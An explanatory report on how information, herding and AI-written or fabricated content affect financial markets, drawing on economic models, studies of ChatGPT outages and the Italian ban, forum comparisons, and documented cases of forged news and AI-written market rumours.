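Investors can also learn from what others do, but a boom can make this information less reliable. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models the arrival of a new technology of unknown quality. Each entrepreneur has some private information about the technology and can see roughly how many others have adopted it. The private information contains individual errors, which average out over many people, and a shared error, which arises because everyone reads the same news and market reports.

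The trouble starts with a false positive, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's term for a bad technology that gets misleadingly good early reports. Suppose entrepreneurs think there is a 35 percent chance that a technology is good, a 60 percent chance that it is bad and looks bad, and a 5 percent chance that it is a false positive. They expect about 70 percent of firms to adopt a good technology, 60 percent to adopt a false positive and 20 percent to adopt one that looks bad, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They then see 60 percent of firms adopt it. That almost rules out a technology that looks bad, and since false positives are rare, the entrepreneurs raise their estimate of the chance that the technology is good from 35 to 81 percent.

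But adoption is a little lower than expected for a good technology. If it stays at 60 percent, the estimate falls to 72 percent after the second observation, 61 after the third and 49 after the fourth. Entrepreneurs who need better than even odds then drop out, although nothing new has happened. In the full model, adoption also responds to beliefs, so optimism and investment raise each other for some time before doubt outweighs optimism.

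During a boom, almost everyone invests, so the few who have seen bad signs and stay out barely affect total investment. Once a slight downturn makes more people act on what they privately know, total investment becomes informative again and beliefs can collapse quickly. This resembles an information cascade, in which everyone rationally copies earlier actions and behaviour no longer reflects new private information. Here, however, some information keeps trickling out and eventually ends the boom. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel find that a planner would discourage some investment in the boom and encourage some in the slump, because people reveal more of what they know when they don't all do the same thing.

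They fitted a larger version of the model to US data from the technology boom of the 1990s, and it produced a boom and recession that broadly resembled the real ones. Since they chose the model's settings to match that period, the resemblance shows only that herding could have produced such a cycle. The model also leaves out banks and debt, so it explains a recession after wasted investment rather than a financial crisis.

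### Overreacting to what everyone knows

An investor who plans to sell the pump maker's shares next month needs to know what other investors will think of the shares then. A forecast that everybody has read helps with this even if it is not very accurate. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that such a forecast can be useful to each investor but harmful to investors as a group.

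In their model, each person tries to stay close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does. The weight on matching others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Everyone sees one public signal with precision α, and each person also has a private signal with precision β. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a precise signal has small errors.) Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β). In equilibrium people give it

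α / (α + (1 − r)β)

which is always more. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 80 percent instead of 50. An investor whose own research values the pump maker at $46, and who reads a public forecast of $52, acts as if the shares were worth $50.80 rather than $49. Everybody leans the same way, so any error in the forecast has an outsized effect on the whole market. Morris and Shin add that people will also do less private research if it costs money, because they make less use of it.

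Better public information can leave people further from the truth. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile.

*The Economist* and others took this as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness. More precise public information does harm only if α/β, the precision of the public signal relative to the private one, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is never larger than one-eighth, so the public signal's error variance would have to be more than eight times that of a single person's private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely because central banks spend far more on research than any one investor. With r at 0.75 and a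 private error variance of 1, people's average squared error is 1.00 without any public signal. It rises to 1.33 when the public signal is one-eighth as precise as the private one, returns to 1.00 when it is half as precise, and falls to 0.68 when they are equally precise.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply with the same title, accepted these conclusions but noted that when r is close to 1, a public signal is better than none only if it is almost as precise as private ones. They also dropped the assumption that public and private errors are unrelated. In one version of their example, the central bank can publish its best estimate, which shares an error with what people already believe, or a cruder estimate whose errors are independent. The best estimate has half the error variance, yet the average squared error is about 0.39 when the bank publishes it and 0.35 when it publishes the cruder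 one. This result depends on how much of the shared error enters the central bank's best estimate. Svensson considered a smaller amount more sensible, and with that amount, publishing the best estimate is better.

Svensson seems to have won the narrower argument about central banks. But the model measures how far people are from the truth, not how much markets move. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) find that when people gain from acting alike, they respond more strongly to public information, which makes the economy as a whole more volatile.

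### If AI changes the cost of checking or faking

None of these models includes AI, so the predictions here are inferences from them and not results that the economists tested.

Cheaper checking could set off a credit crunch without any bad news. In the land example, drilling becomes worthwhile once it costs less than $224,000. If an AI tool cut the cost to $200,000, firms would reduce their loans to $6.25 million to prevent drilling, and lending would fall by 11 percent. If checking were free, the 92 firms with good land would borrow in full, and long booms would no longer make crashes worse. Even then, production in Gorton and Ordoñez's simulation is lower and more volatile than if checking were impossible.

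Easier checking looks more beneficial in the other models. If AI relieved the shortage of skilled loan officers, banks in Asriyan and colleagues' model would study more projects during a boom and rebuild their knowledge faster afterwards. More precise private information always helps in Morris and Shin's model. Entrepreneurs facing a new technology should also recognise a false positive sooner, provided their AI tools find new evidence and don't just summarise the news reports that misled everyone.

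If false signals became easier to produce, they could at first either prolong a calm or reduce lending. Forged documents that made collateral harder to examine would prolong the calm in Gorton and Ordoñez's model and make the eventual crash larger. A false story that seven more plots had gone bad would cut lending by 17 percent, just as a true one would, for as long as lenders believed it. If forgeries made projects harder to study, banks would rely more on collateral and be more exposed to a fall in property prices.

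False positives would become more common too, but investors who knew this would be harder to fool. If they raised their estimate of the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to 20, and lowered the chance that the technology looks bad by the same 15 points, the first observation would raise their estimate that the technology is good to only 51 percent instead of 81. The most dangerous period might be after fakes have become common but before investors notice. The model cannot capture this, because its investors always know the true odds.

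Svensson's defence of public information would also be weaker, because it assumes that the public source is accurate. That assumption is reasonable for a central bank but much less so for a social media feed full of fabricated posts. Suppose fakes quadruple the error variance of a public signal that was previously as precise as private research, and r is still 0.75. Even investors who know about the fakes would give the signal a weight of 50 percent, although its accuracy justifies only 20 percent. Their average squared error would rise from 0.68 to 1.25, which is worse than if they had only their private research.

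The effect of a signal that everyone reads depends largely on what it replaces. Asriyan and colleagues assume that studying a project reveals the truth about it, so their model does not cover banks that share a faulty screening tool. Gorton and Ordoñez already assume that all lenders hear bad news at once, which is partly why credit falls so abruptly in their model. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, replacing separate research with a shared AI summary would turn individual errors, which average out, into common ones, which can start a boom. It would also bring investors closer to the case that Morris, Shin and Tong described, where the public signal repeats a mistake that people have already made privately. An AI summary could then leave prices further from fundamental value than a less accurate source with independent errors would.

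## Does AI-written analysis inform investors or drown out real information?

When people lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, investors traded less and analysts made worse forecasts, so the tool was probably helping them understand companies. But this evidence covers only what people lose when they can't use AI themselves, not how much harder research becomes when everyone else uses AI to write. Economists have mostly theory and a comparison of two investor forums to answer that second question.

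### How much of the text is AI-written?

By 2024, LLMs were writing up to a quarter of the text in company press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 537,413 releases from January 2022 to September 2024. The share of LLM-written text rose steeply from early 2023 and levelled off around the end of that year.

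Hirshleifer and colleagues found less AI-written text on investor forums when they ran about 57,600 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,800 WallStreetBets posts and comments through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. They also cite Blankespoor, deHaan and Li, who found that AI use in company filings was highest in those made before selling new securities. Jenna Russell and colleagues estimated that AI had at least partly written about 9 percent of the articles US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025.

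| Text | Date | Estimated AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Press releases on PR Newswire | September 2024 | 16.5% |
| Seeking Alpha articles | Late 2023 (peak) | 13.7% |
| Seeking Alpha articles | End of 2024 | about 3% |
| WallStreetBets posts and comments | End of 2024 | about 7% |
| Filings for new securities | 2024 | 2.5–4.5% |
| US newspaper articles online | Summer 2025 | about 9% |

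These numbers are only roughly comparable because Liang and colleagues estimate the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or heavily changed, while Hirshleifer and colleagues average the probability that each article involved AI. Most of the estimates are also two years old, and the shares have probably risen since.

Liang and colleagues estimate how much of a batch of releases is AI-written, rather than whether any single release is. They compare how often words appear in human releases from before ChatGPT and in similar LLM-generated releases, then look for the mixture of the two that best matches the new batch. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in a new batch, AI probably wrote a quarter of them, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The actual method uses many words at once.

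Liang and colleagues tested their method on batches with a known amount of AI text. It estimated 2 to 3 percent in batches that had none and about 27 percent in batches that had 25 percent, so Newswire's true share might be nearer 21 percent than 24. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily and text from models that imitate human writing well, so they suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. The levelling off may partly reflect AI text becoming harder to detect.

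GPTZero classifies one article at a time. In outside tests on medium and long passages, it wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of human texts and missed at most 5 percent of AI texts. Even with error rates this low, many of its flags can be wrong when AI text is rare. If 30 of 1,000 articles are AI-written, it should catch 28 or 29 of them and also flag about 10 human ones, so roughly a quarter of its flags would be wrong. GPTZero also needs a reasonable amount of text, so Hirshleifer and colleagues had to drop the 91 percent of WallStreetBets messages that were too short.

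The fall on Seeking Alpha followed an editorial ban on AI-written articles. Some authors presumably stopped using AI, and others may have learned to hide it.

None of these methods measures whether a text is informative, so the share of AI text is a poor guide to the share of worthless text. If the pump maker's finance department uses an LLM to polish an accurate release about its lost orders, the AI share goes up but nobody is worse informed.

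### When ChatGPT was unavailable

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority unexpectedly banned ChatGPT, and the ban lasted about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian share analysts, who lost access to the tool, with foreign analysts, who did not. Both groups covered the same companies and had the same company news.

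The Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI writing, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts. The effect was larger among analysts who had a technical background or whose earlier reports had looked AI-written, which makes it less likely that another event in Italy that month was the cause. Forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry information. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, perhaps because they had anticipated less of the news.

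Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, also widened. Dealers widen spreads when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. Some Italians could get around the ban with software that hid their location, so the effects of losing ChatGPT may have been larger than measured.

An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 percent during the ban. But investors may have expected the ban to hurt those companies' own work, so this result doesn't show that prices contained less information.

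*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines US shares during ChatGPT outages. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose institutional shareholders trade often, as one would expect if people were using ChatGPT to digest the news.

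Each trade also moved prices less during outages, and returns varied less. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer informed people were trading. They also conclude that trading with ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. This result is the most relevant to fundamental value, but a temporary outage cannot show it directly. In a 2024 draft, they describe estimating how much each company's investors relied on AI from the fall in its trading during outages, and then relating this estimate to how informative its prices were. But companies with many ChatGPT users among their investors may have been easier to understand in the first place, which could also explain why their prices were more informative.

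The same draft found that spreads narrowed during outages, whereas they widened during the Italian ban. Both results could be right. In a short outage, the best-informed traders may stay away, so dealers feel safer and narrow their spreads. Over several weeks, analysts publish less and everyone is more uncertain, so dealers widen spreads to protect themselves. But nobody has tested this explanation, and neither result alone proves that AI makes markets more or less liquid.

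Other researchers also find that investors were using ChatGPT. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) measured trading in five-minute intervals and found that the trading volume of retail investors, individuals investing their own money, fell by 5.6 percent during ChatGPT outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which retail trades began to follow the AI's reading of company news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following it during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had traded in line with similar AI readings for years before the release.

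The gains seem unevenly spread. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 percent more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that did not. Other kinds of fund saw no significant gain. Higher profits for some funds don't prove that prices became more accurate, because those profits can come at other investors' expense. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied records of investors' conversations with a chatbot and found that heavier use was associated with more informed trading but lower liquidity, meaning shares were harder to trade without moving the price.

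An outage stops readers from using ChatGPT, but everything it has already written stays online. The outage studies can therefore detect the benefit of AI as a research assistant but can hardly detect any harm from AI-written clutter. The Italian ban also stopped some AI writing, but only in one country and for a month. These findings therefore don't rule out the possibility that AI will make prices less informative.

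The 2023 tools are also a poor guide to today's. Current models can work through a full set of filings with little supervision, so losing access to them might hurt investors more. But investors who lose one chatbot can now switch to another. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a newer study that accounts for this by separating failures at one provider from failures at several. The study covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025.

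Far more people also use the tools. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half were already using generative AI. Cheng told Lee that prices improved when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT, and that the improvement might not last once everybody does. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which prices improve as adoption begins to spread, then worsen because users increasingly make the same errors.

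### What happens to company reports

AI can help investors only if the material it reads contains useful information, and companies may change what they publish once they know software will read it.

In October 2025, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), a prominent paper on the benefits of AI-written analysis, because a co-author could not reproduce key results using the method it described. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents were much shorter than the originals and explained share price reactions better. It had also reported that companies with padded documents had less efficient prices.

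That February, Nikolaev had already withdrawn the preprint of another joint paper, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024). The paper had reported that GPT-4 beat human analysts at predicting whether earnings would rise or fall. The result may still be right, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises a 2024 study of conference calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Some participants read AI summaries suited to their level of knowledge, and others read the raw transcripts. The summaries improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18 percent for sophisticated participants and 7 percent for the rest. The result is plausible, but three of the study's five authors also wrote the withdrawn paper. The transcripts also dated from 2010 to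 2022, so the model's training data may have included how some of the companies later fared, which could have influenced its summaries.

Companies began adapting to software before LLMs were common. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang found that US companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads made them easier for software to process. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that have negative meanings in finance, and these companies then used fewer of the listed words. A company might write that orders had "moved out" instead of admitting that a customer had cancelled them. A program that counts negative words would then rate the report more favourably, though the business has not improved. An LLM should be harder to game because it processes words in context, but a company can run its draft through the same LLM that investors use and rewrite it until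 the summary sounds good.

AI might also lead companies to publish less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, models a manager who can reveal or withhold a forecast. In the model, human readers sometimes overlook a forecast, while AI never does, but AI sometimes invents one when the company has stayed silent. Silence becomes more attractive because a silent company can be mistaken for one that issued good news, and because investors who know this trust real forecasts less.

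The paper tests this on managers' forecasts from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose analysts had technical backgrounds issued fewer forecasts relative to other companies, a drop equal to 19.8 percent of the average rate. Before the release, forecasting in the two groups had followed similar trends. Investors processed the remaining forecasts faster, but share prices showed no significant net gain in information.

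Faster reading and a smaller supply of information roughly cancelled out. But the measure of AI use is weak, partly because it relies on a survey that found only a small difference between groups. In that survey, 46 percent of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, against 40 percent of those with business, economics or communication degrees. Analysts with technical degrees may also follow companies whose own business ChatGPT disrupted, and managers at those companies may have stopped forecasting next year's sales because they could no longer predict them.

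### Cheap lies and lost readers

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) gives the fullest argument for harm. In its model, producers publish true or false content and earn advertising revenue when readers visit. Some readers can tell the difference without effort and ignore false content, while the rest cannot. Producers therefore choose between true content, which is expensive to produce but attracts everyone, and false content, which is cheap but attracts only readers who cannot check it.

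Let ω be the share of readers who can check, and θ the cost of a lie relative to the cost of a truth. If both kinds of reader value information equally, producers publish only the truth when

ω + θ > 1

If half of readers can check, lies stay out of the market as long as they cost more than half as much as the truth. Below that, the share of new content that is false is

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

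where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly readers respond to more content. With σ at 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their charts, and half of readers able to check, 56 percent of new content is false when lies cost 40 percent as much as the truth. The share rises to 80 percent when lies cost 31 percent as much, and to 94 percent when they cost a fifth. A modest fall in the cost of lying can therefore turn an honest market into a mostly dishonest one. It does not become completely dishonest, because as truth gets scarcer, readers who can check spend more time on each true item.

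Better checking has the opposite effect. If lies cost 31 percent as much as the truth, the market returns to truthful information once 69 percent of readers can check what they read. AI could help readers check claims or help producers evade those checks. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say it is an open question which effect is stronger, but they presume that evasion is winning because people do not constantly verify what they read.

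AI can also reduce the supply of truthful information without spreading lies. If readers get their answers from a chatbot that has absorbed the original reporting, the reporter's website loses visits and revenue. The model assumes that information goes out of date and that producing more of it requires some existing knowledge. With the values used for the charts and no lies, the long-run stock of truthful information falls by about 19 percent when the share of reading time captured by intermediaries such as chatbots rises from 20 to 40 percent. Above about 50 percent, the stock eventually shrinks to zero. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on the news industry.

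Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the paper extends his earlier work with Grossman to AI. In both, people stop paying for information once others can take the benefit for free. But research on shares differs from news, because an investor can profit by trading before others learn the result. The model also leaves out subscriptions, which many financial publishers sell. It therefore fits a free news site much better than a fund's private research on the pump maker, although private researchers also read the news.

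In a published discussion of the paper, Li (2025) similarly distinguishes news, which is rewarded largely by attention, from fields such as science, where patents, subscriptions and grants provide other rewards. She adds that those fields could come to resemble news if AI becomes the usual way to look things up. She also objects that the paper lacks even a rough calibration, so readers cannot tell how large the effects would be or which matters most.

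The model also leaves out reputation. What a producer publishes today does not affect its future profits, so a newspaper caught lying loses no readers the next year. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on this assumption. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell, including trust in that newspaper, but their daily visits to it rose by 2.5 percent. After five months, the newspaper had kept 1.1 percent more of its subscribers in this group, which cut cancellations by about a third.

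Fakes can evidently make a trusted source more valuable, but the people in this experiment already read a reputable newspaper. The result doesn't show that someone who gets share tips from anonymous accounts would start paying for research. A new publisher with honest reporters also doesn't yet have the reputation it would need to benefit.

Legal penalties also discourage some lies. The pump maker's chief executive risks prosecution for certifying false accounts, so lying may leave her far worse off than telling the truth. An anonymous poster who has never opened the accounts risks very little by making false claims about them. If the model is right, commentary should deteriorate before official filings do.

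### Two forums, two outcomes

Hirshleifer and colleagues take up Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's argument by comparing Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, with WallStreetBets, where they don't. They ask whether AI use is associated with better information on Seeking Alpha and worse information on WallStreetBets.

On Seeking Alpha, authors used AI more when research was harder. The estimated probability of AI use was 22 percent higher, relative to the average, when an author covered a company for the first time in six months, and it was also higher for companies with little news or few analysts. The tone of AI articles predicted returns better than the tone of human ones. When an article's tone was one standard deviation more positive, the share's return over the next five trading days was 0.35 percentage points higher if AI had written the article than if a human had. The price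 did not reverse in the following week, as it probably would have if the article had merely excited people. Spreads were about 5 percent narrower after AI articles appeared.

On WallStreetBets, users were 44 to 55 percent more likely to use AI in their posts after heavy retail buying of a share. The tone of AI posts influenced the comments below them about twice as strongly as that of human posts, but it did not predict returns. In the five days after an AI post, trading volume was unusually high, and the odds of an extreme upward jump in the share price were 44 percent higher.

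The contrast fits the theory, but it doesn't show that AI improved one forum and harmed the other. People on WallStreetBets turned to AI when a share was already popular, so the excitement may have caused both the posts and the jumps. Seeking Alpha's users are richer, older and more experienced, and its authors get paid for articles, so editing may not fully explain the better results there. The human articles on Seeking Alpha were also a weak benchmark, since a positive tone in them predicted slightly negative returns.

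The patterns in how authors and commenters used AI came mostly from before Seeking Alpha banned AI writing, and too few AI articles appeared afterwards for a reliable comparison. This is unfortunate because the ban is close to the experiment that the outage studies lack. If AI clutter had been crowding out good research, careful authors should have gained readers after the ban, and the stock prices of the companies they covered should have predicted later earnings better.

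### How much does clutter dilute the evidence?

Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that the pump maker's next earnings will beat or miss expectations. A genuine report is right 70 percent of the time. A report whose author did no research, whether a person or an LLM, is right 50 percent of the time. If 80 percent of reports are uninformed and she picks one at random, it will be right 54 percent of the time:

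0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54

If a genuine report predicts that earnings will beat expectations, the odds rise from even to 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. A random report raises them only to 0.54/0.46, or 1.17 to 1. Five independent random reports that agree raise them to 1.17^5, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a 69 percent chance. So five agreeing random reports provide about as much evidence as one genuine report.

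Five random reports all agree only about 7 percent of the time. When they conflict, the investor has to follow the majority. She would need to read about 43 reports for the majority to be right 70 percent of the time. If many of the reports repeat the same source or come from similar models, 43 would not be enough.

Reputation helps her a great deal. If she knows an outlet where 90 percent of reports are genuine, a report from it is right 68 percent of the time, and she can ignore the rest of the internet. A checking tool that takes little effort to use also helps, depending on its accuracy. The table assumes a tool that wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine reports and catches either 50 or 90 percent of uninformed ones.

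| How she chooses a report | Share that are genuine | Chance it is right | Agreeing reports equal to one genuine report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 20% | 54% | 5.3 |
| After a check that catches half | 31% | 56% | 3.4 |
| After a check that catches 90% | 69% | 64% | 1.5 |
| From a reputable outlet | 90% | 68% | 1.1 |

A useful check for missing research would compare a report's claims with the company's accounts. Today's LLMs could do some of that cheaply, but a judgement about next year's orders is much harder to check. An AI detector would not be a good tool for this because it looks for AI writing, not missing research. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, expects that as AI makes trading signals cheap to generate, the challenge will be to determine which are real.

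Reputations also form slowly when luck plays such a large part. Suppose the investor starts with the view that one author in five is genuine. If an author gets 14 of 20 predictions right, the chance that he is genuine rises to only 56 percent. If he gets 28 of 40 right, it rises to 87 percent, but an author who makes one prediction a quarter needs ten years to make 40. Someone with an LLM could open hundreds of accounts and later advertise the luckiest. Seeking Alpha makes authors disclose their identity privately and forbids multiple accounts, while WallStreetBets has neither rule.

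AI-written clutter may make prices less accurate, but by less than it misleads the average reader. If a few funds can identify the genuine reports and have enough money to trade on them, the clutter mostly hurts investors who cannot. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random trading by confused investors even raises the reward for good research.

The example so far keeps the number of genuine reports fixed, but the greater danger in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model is that fewer will be written. If half the writers of genuine reports stopped because readers couldn't recognise their work, only 11 percent of reports would be genuine, and it would take nine or ten agreeing reports to match one genuine report. Filters and reputations help investors find good research, but they cannot replace research that was never done. The closest sign so far that the supply of information is shrinking is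 that managers issued fewer forecasts after ChatGPT's release, though this has other possible explanations.

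## What have fabricated filings, news and images done to prices?

A forged announcement can move a price within minutes, much faster than AI-written clutter could. In the best-known cases, heavily traded shares regained most of their losses the same day, and the largest price moves did not require AI. The most detailed accounts of AI-written market rumours come from China, where regulators and police announced several penalties in 2026.

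| Date | False story | AI used? | Largest price move | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2000 | Emulex's chief executive had resigned and its profit was really a loss | No | Emulex down 59% | Trading halt after 16 minutes, recovery the same day |
| April 2013 | Explosions at the White House | No | US shares down about 1% | Minutes |
| May 2015 | Takeover bid for Avon | No | Avon up 20% | Same day |
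| May 2023 | Explosion near the Pentagon | Probably | US shares down about 0.3% | Minutes |
| November 2023 | Damage at a Chinese soda ash plant | Yes | None reported | Not reported |
| April 2025 | 90-day pause in US tariffs | No | US shares up by over $2 trillion | Minutes |
| February 2026 | Higher tax on Chinese internet companies | In part | Tencent down 6.3% | Partial recovery the same day |

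### Forgeries before generative AI

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student, was betting that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80, but a week later the price had passed $113 and he had lost more than $97,000. According to the SEC (2000), he emailed a fake press release in Emulex's name to Internet Wire, a distributor of company announcements where he had recently worked. The release stated that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the accounts and that the company would restate a reported profit as a loss.

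Internet Wire issued Jakob's false release at 9.30 the next morning. At 10.13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and over the next 16 minutes Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq then learned from Emulex that the release was false and halted trading. When trading resumed later that day, the price recovered to close at $105.75. No one who passed the release on had found out in time whether Emulex had written it.

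Jakob made about $54,000 by closing his bet while the price was falling. He then bought 3,500 shares near the bottom and made another $186,000 when the price recovered, which was more than three-quarters of his profit. A forger can profit twice because he knows the price will probably come back. An investor who sold 100 shares at $43 missed the recovery and received $6,275 less than the shares were worth at the close. A judge sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that he also had to give up about $353,000, which covered his gains, the losses he had avoided and interest, and pay a penalty of $102,642.

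On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. US share prices fell by about 1 percent in roughly two minutes, taking about $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Associated Press denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility, and it seems to have wanted publicity rather than profit. Trading programs that scan headlines probably did much of the early selling, since few people could have read the post and sold so quickly.

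On 14 May 2015 a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners obtained access to EDGAR, the SEC's filing database. Courthouse News reported that the firm filed a false offer that day to buy all of Avon, the cosmetics company, for $18.75 a share, 181 percent above the market price. According to Fortune (2015), anyone with an EDGAR username and password could file a document that appeared under Avon's name, and the SEC did not verify those logins. The SEC received about 4,000 filings a day and held filers responsible for the truth of their own documents. The false offer was still on the SEC's website when Fortune asked about it.

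Avon's shares rose by 20 percent. If investors had fully believed in the bid, the price should have gone most of the way to $18.75, a rise of 181 percent. A 20 percent rise is roughly what one would expect if they thought the bid had a one-in-nine chance of being real (20 divided by 181). Investors were therefore mostly sceptical even though the bid appeared on an official channel, perhaps because nobody had heard of the bidder.

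The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia. It alleged that Nedko Nedev, a Bulgarian trader, had made about $5,000 by selling part of a losing position in Avon at the inflated price. Within three weeks, the SEC had frozen two accounts holding about $2 million. The case ended almost five years later. According to the SEC (2020), two trading firms agreed to pay $1 million in penalties without admitting anything, and a court ordered Nedev, who had not defended himself, to pay $470,000. The SEC dropped its case against PTG because the firm did not exist.

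### A fake image and a mistaken headline

On 22 May 2023 Twitter users shared a picture, probably AI-generated, of black smoke beside a building that was supposed to be the Pentagon. Several accounts with paid verification badges passed it on, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes. The local fire department denied that there had been an explosion.

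The image was more vivid than the twelve-word message from 2013, but prices moved about a third as far, probably in part because the earlier message came from a real news agency's account. An injured president would also have been bigger news than smoke near an office building, and traders may have learned from 2013, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices had been tumbling because of new US tariffs. Accounts on X posted that Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Hassett had actually given a noncommittal answer when a television interviewer asked about a pause. CNBC put the headline on air and Reuters repeated it. US shares gained more than $2 trillion in value in about ten minutes, then lost most of it when the White House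 called the report fake.

The false headline required no AI, and perhaps no intent to deceive. It moved prices so far because investors were eager for news of this decision and two trusted newsrooms repeated the claim. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries except China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent. People who had bought on the false headline and kept their shares profited, while those who sold after the denial missed the gain.

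Criminals can also profit from deepfakes of executives (AI-made video or audio that imitates them) without moving a price. In early 2024, criminals used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. That April, India's National Stock Exchange warned investors about faked videos in which its chief executive appeared to recommend shares. Such videos could push up a small company's share price, but it would be hard to show how much of a rise came from one video.

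### Seventeen articles about soda ash

Soda ash is a powder used to make glass. Chinese traders buy and sell soda ash futures, which are contracts to trade it at a set price on a later date. If a large producer stops work, supply falls and the futures price should rise.

In November 2023 Sun Zheyuan, a 26-year-old private investor from Chengdu, was trading these futures. He also ran an account called Dikan on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, and used AI tools to turn online rumours into articles. According to Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*, on 28 November he posted four similar articles in about two hours, claiming that a boiler had failed at a soda ash company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he posted 13 more in 42 minutes, claiming that an earthquake had damaged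 the company's factory.

The 17 articles drew 8,794 reads within a day of each batch appearing, and two of them drew 45 percent of those reads. Some investors asked the company whether the stories were true, and others complained to the regulator's hotline. The company's lawyers told Sun to stop.

Sun made 85,028.85 yuan (about $12,000) on soda ash futures during this period. In August 2026, nearly three years later, the securities regulator in Sichuan province confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website, reports that he denied affecting the market and said his profits had not come from the false stories. The regulator rejected both arguments without showing that the price had moved. It held that he had disrupted the normal flow of information, and that its standard method counts any profit from futures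 trades made during the offence.

The OECD's *Investor Fined for Using AI to Spread False Market Information* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as direct harm to market integrity. That may fairly describe what Sun attempted, but the published accounts report no change in the futures price, and fewer than 9,000 reads is a small audience for a national commodity market. Sun may have profited from a price change he didn't cause.

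The penalty looks severe, but how well it deters other forgers depends on how often the regulator catches them. A forger who keeps 85,000 yuan if he isn't caught and loses 400,000 if he is will make money on average unless the regulator catches him more than about 18 percent of the time.

### The tax rumour of February 2026

The largest price moves in the Chinese cases involved people who made no illegal profit. On Sunday 1 February 2026 China's three big telecoms companies announced that value-added tax (VAT) on services such as broadband and mobile data had risen from 6 to 9 percent. The announcement was true, and investors began to wonder whether internet companies would face a similar increase.

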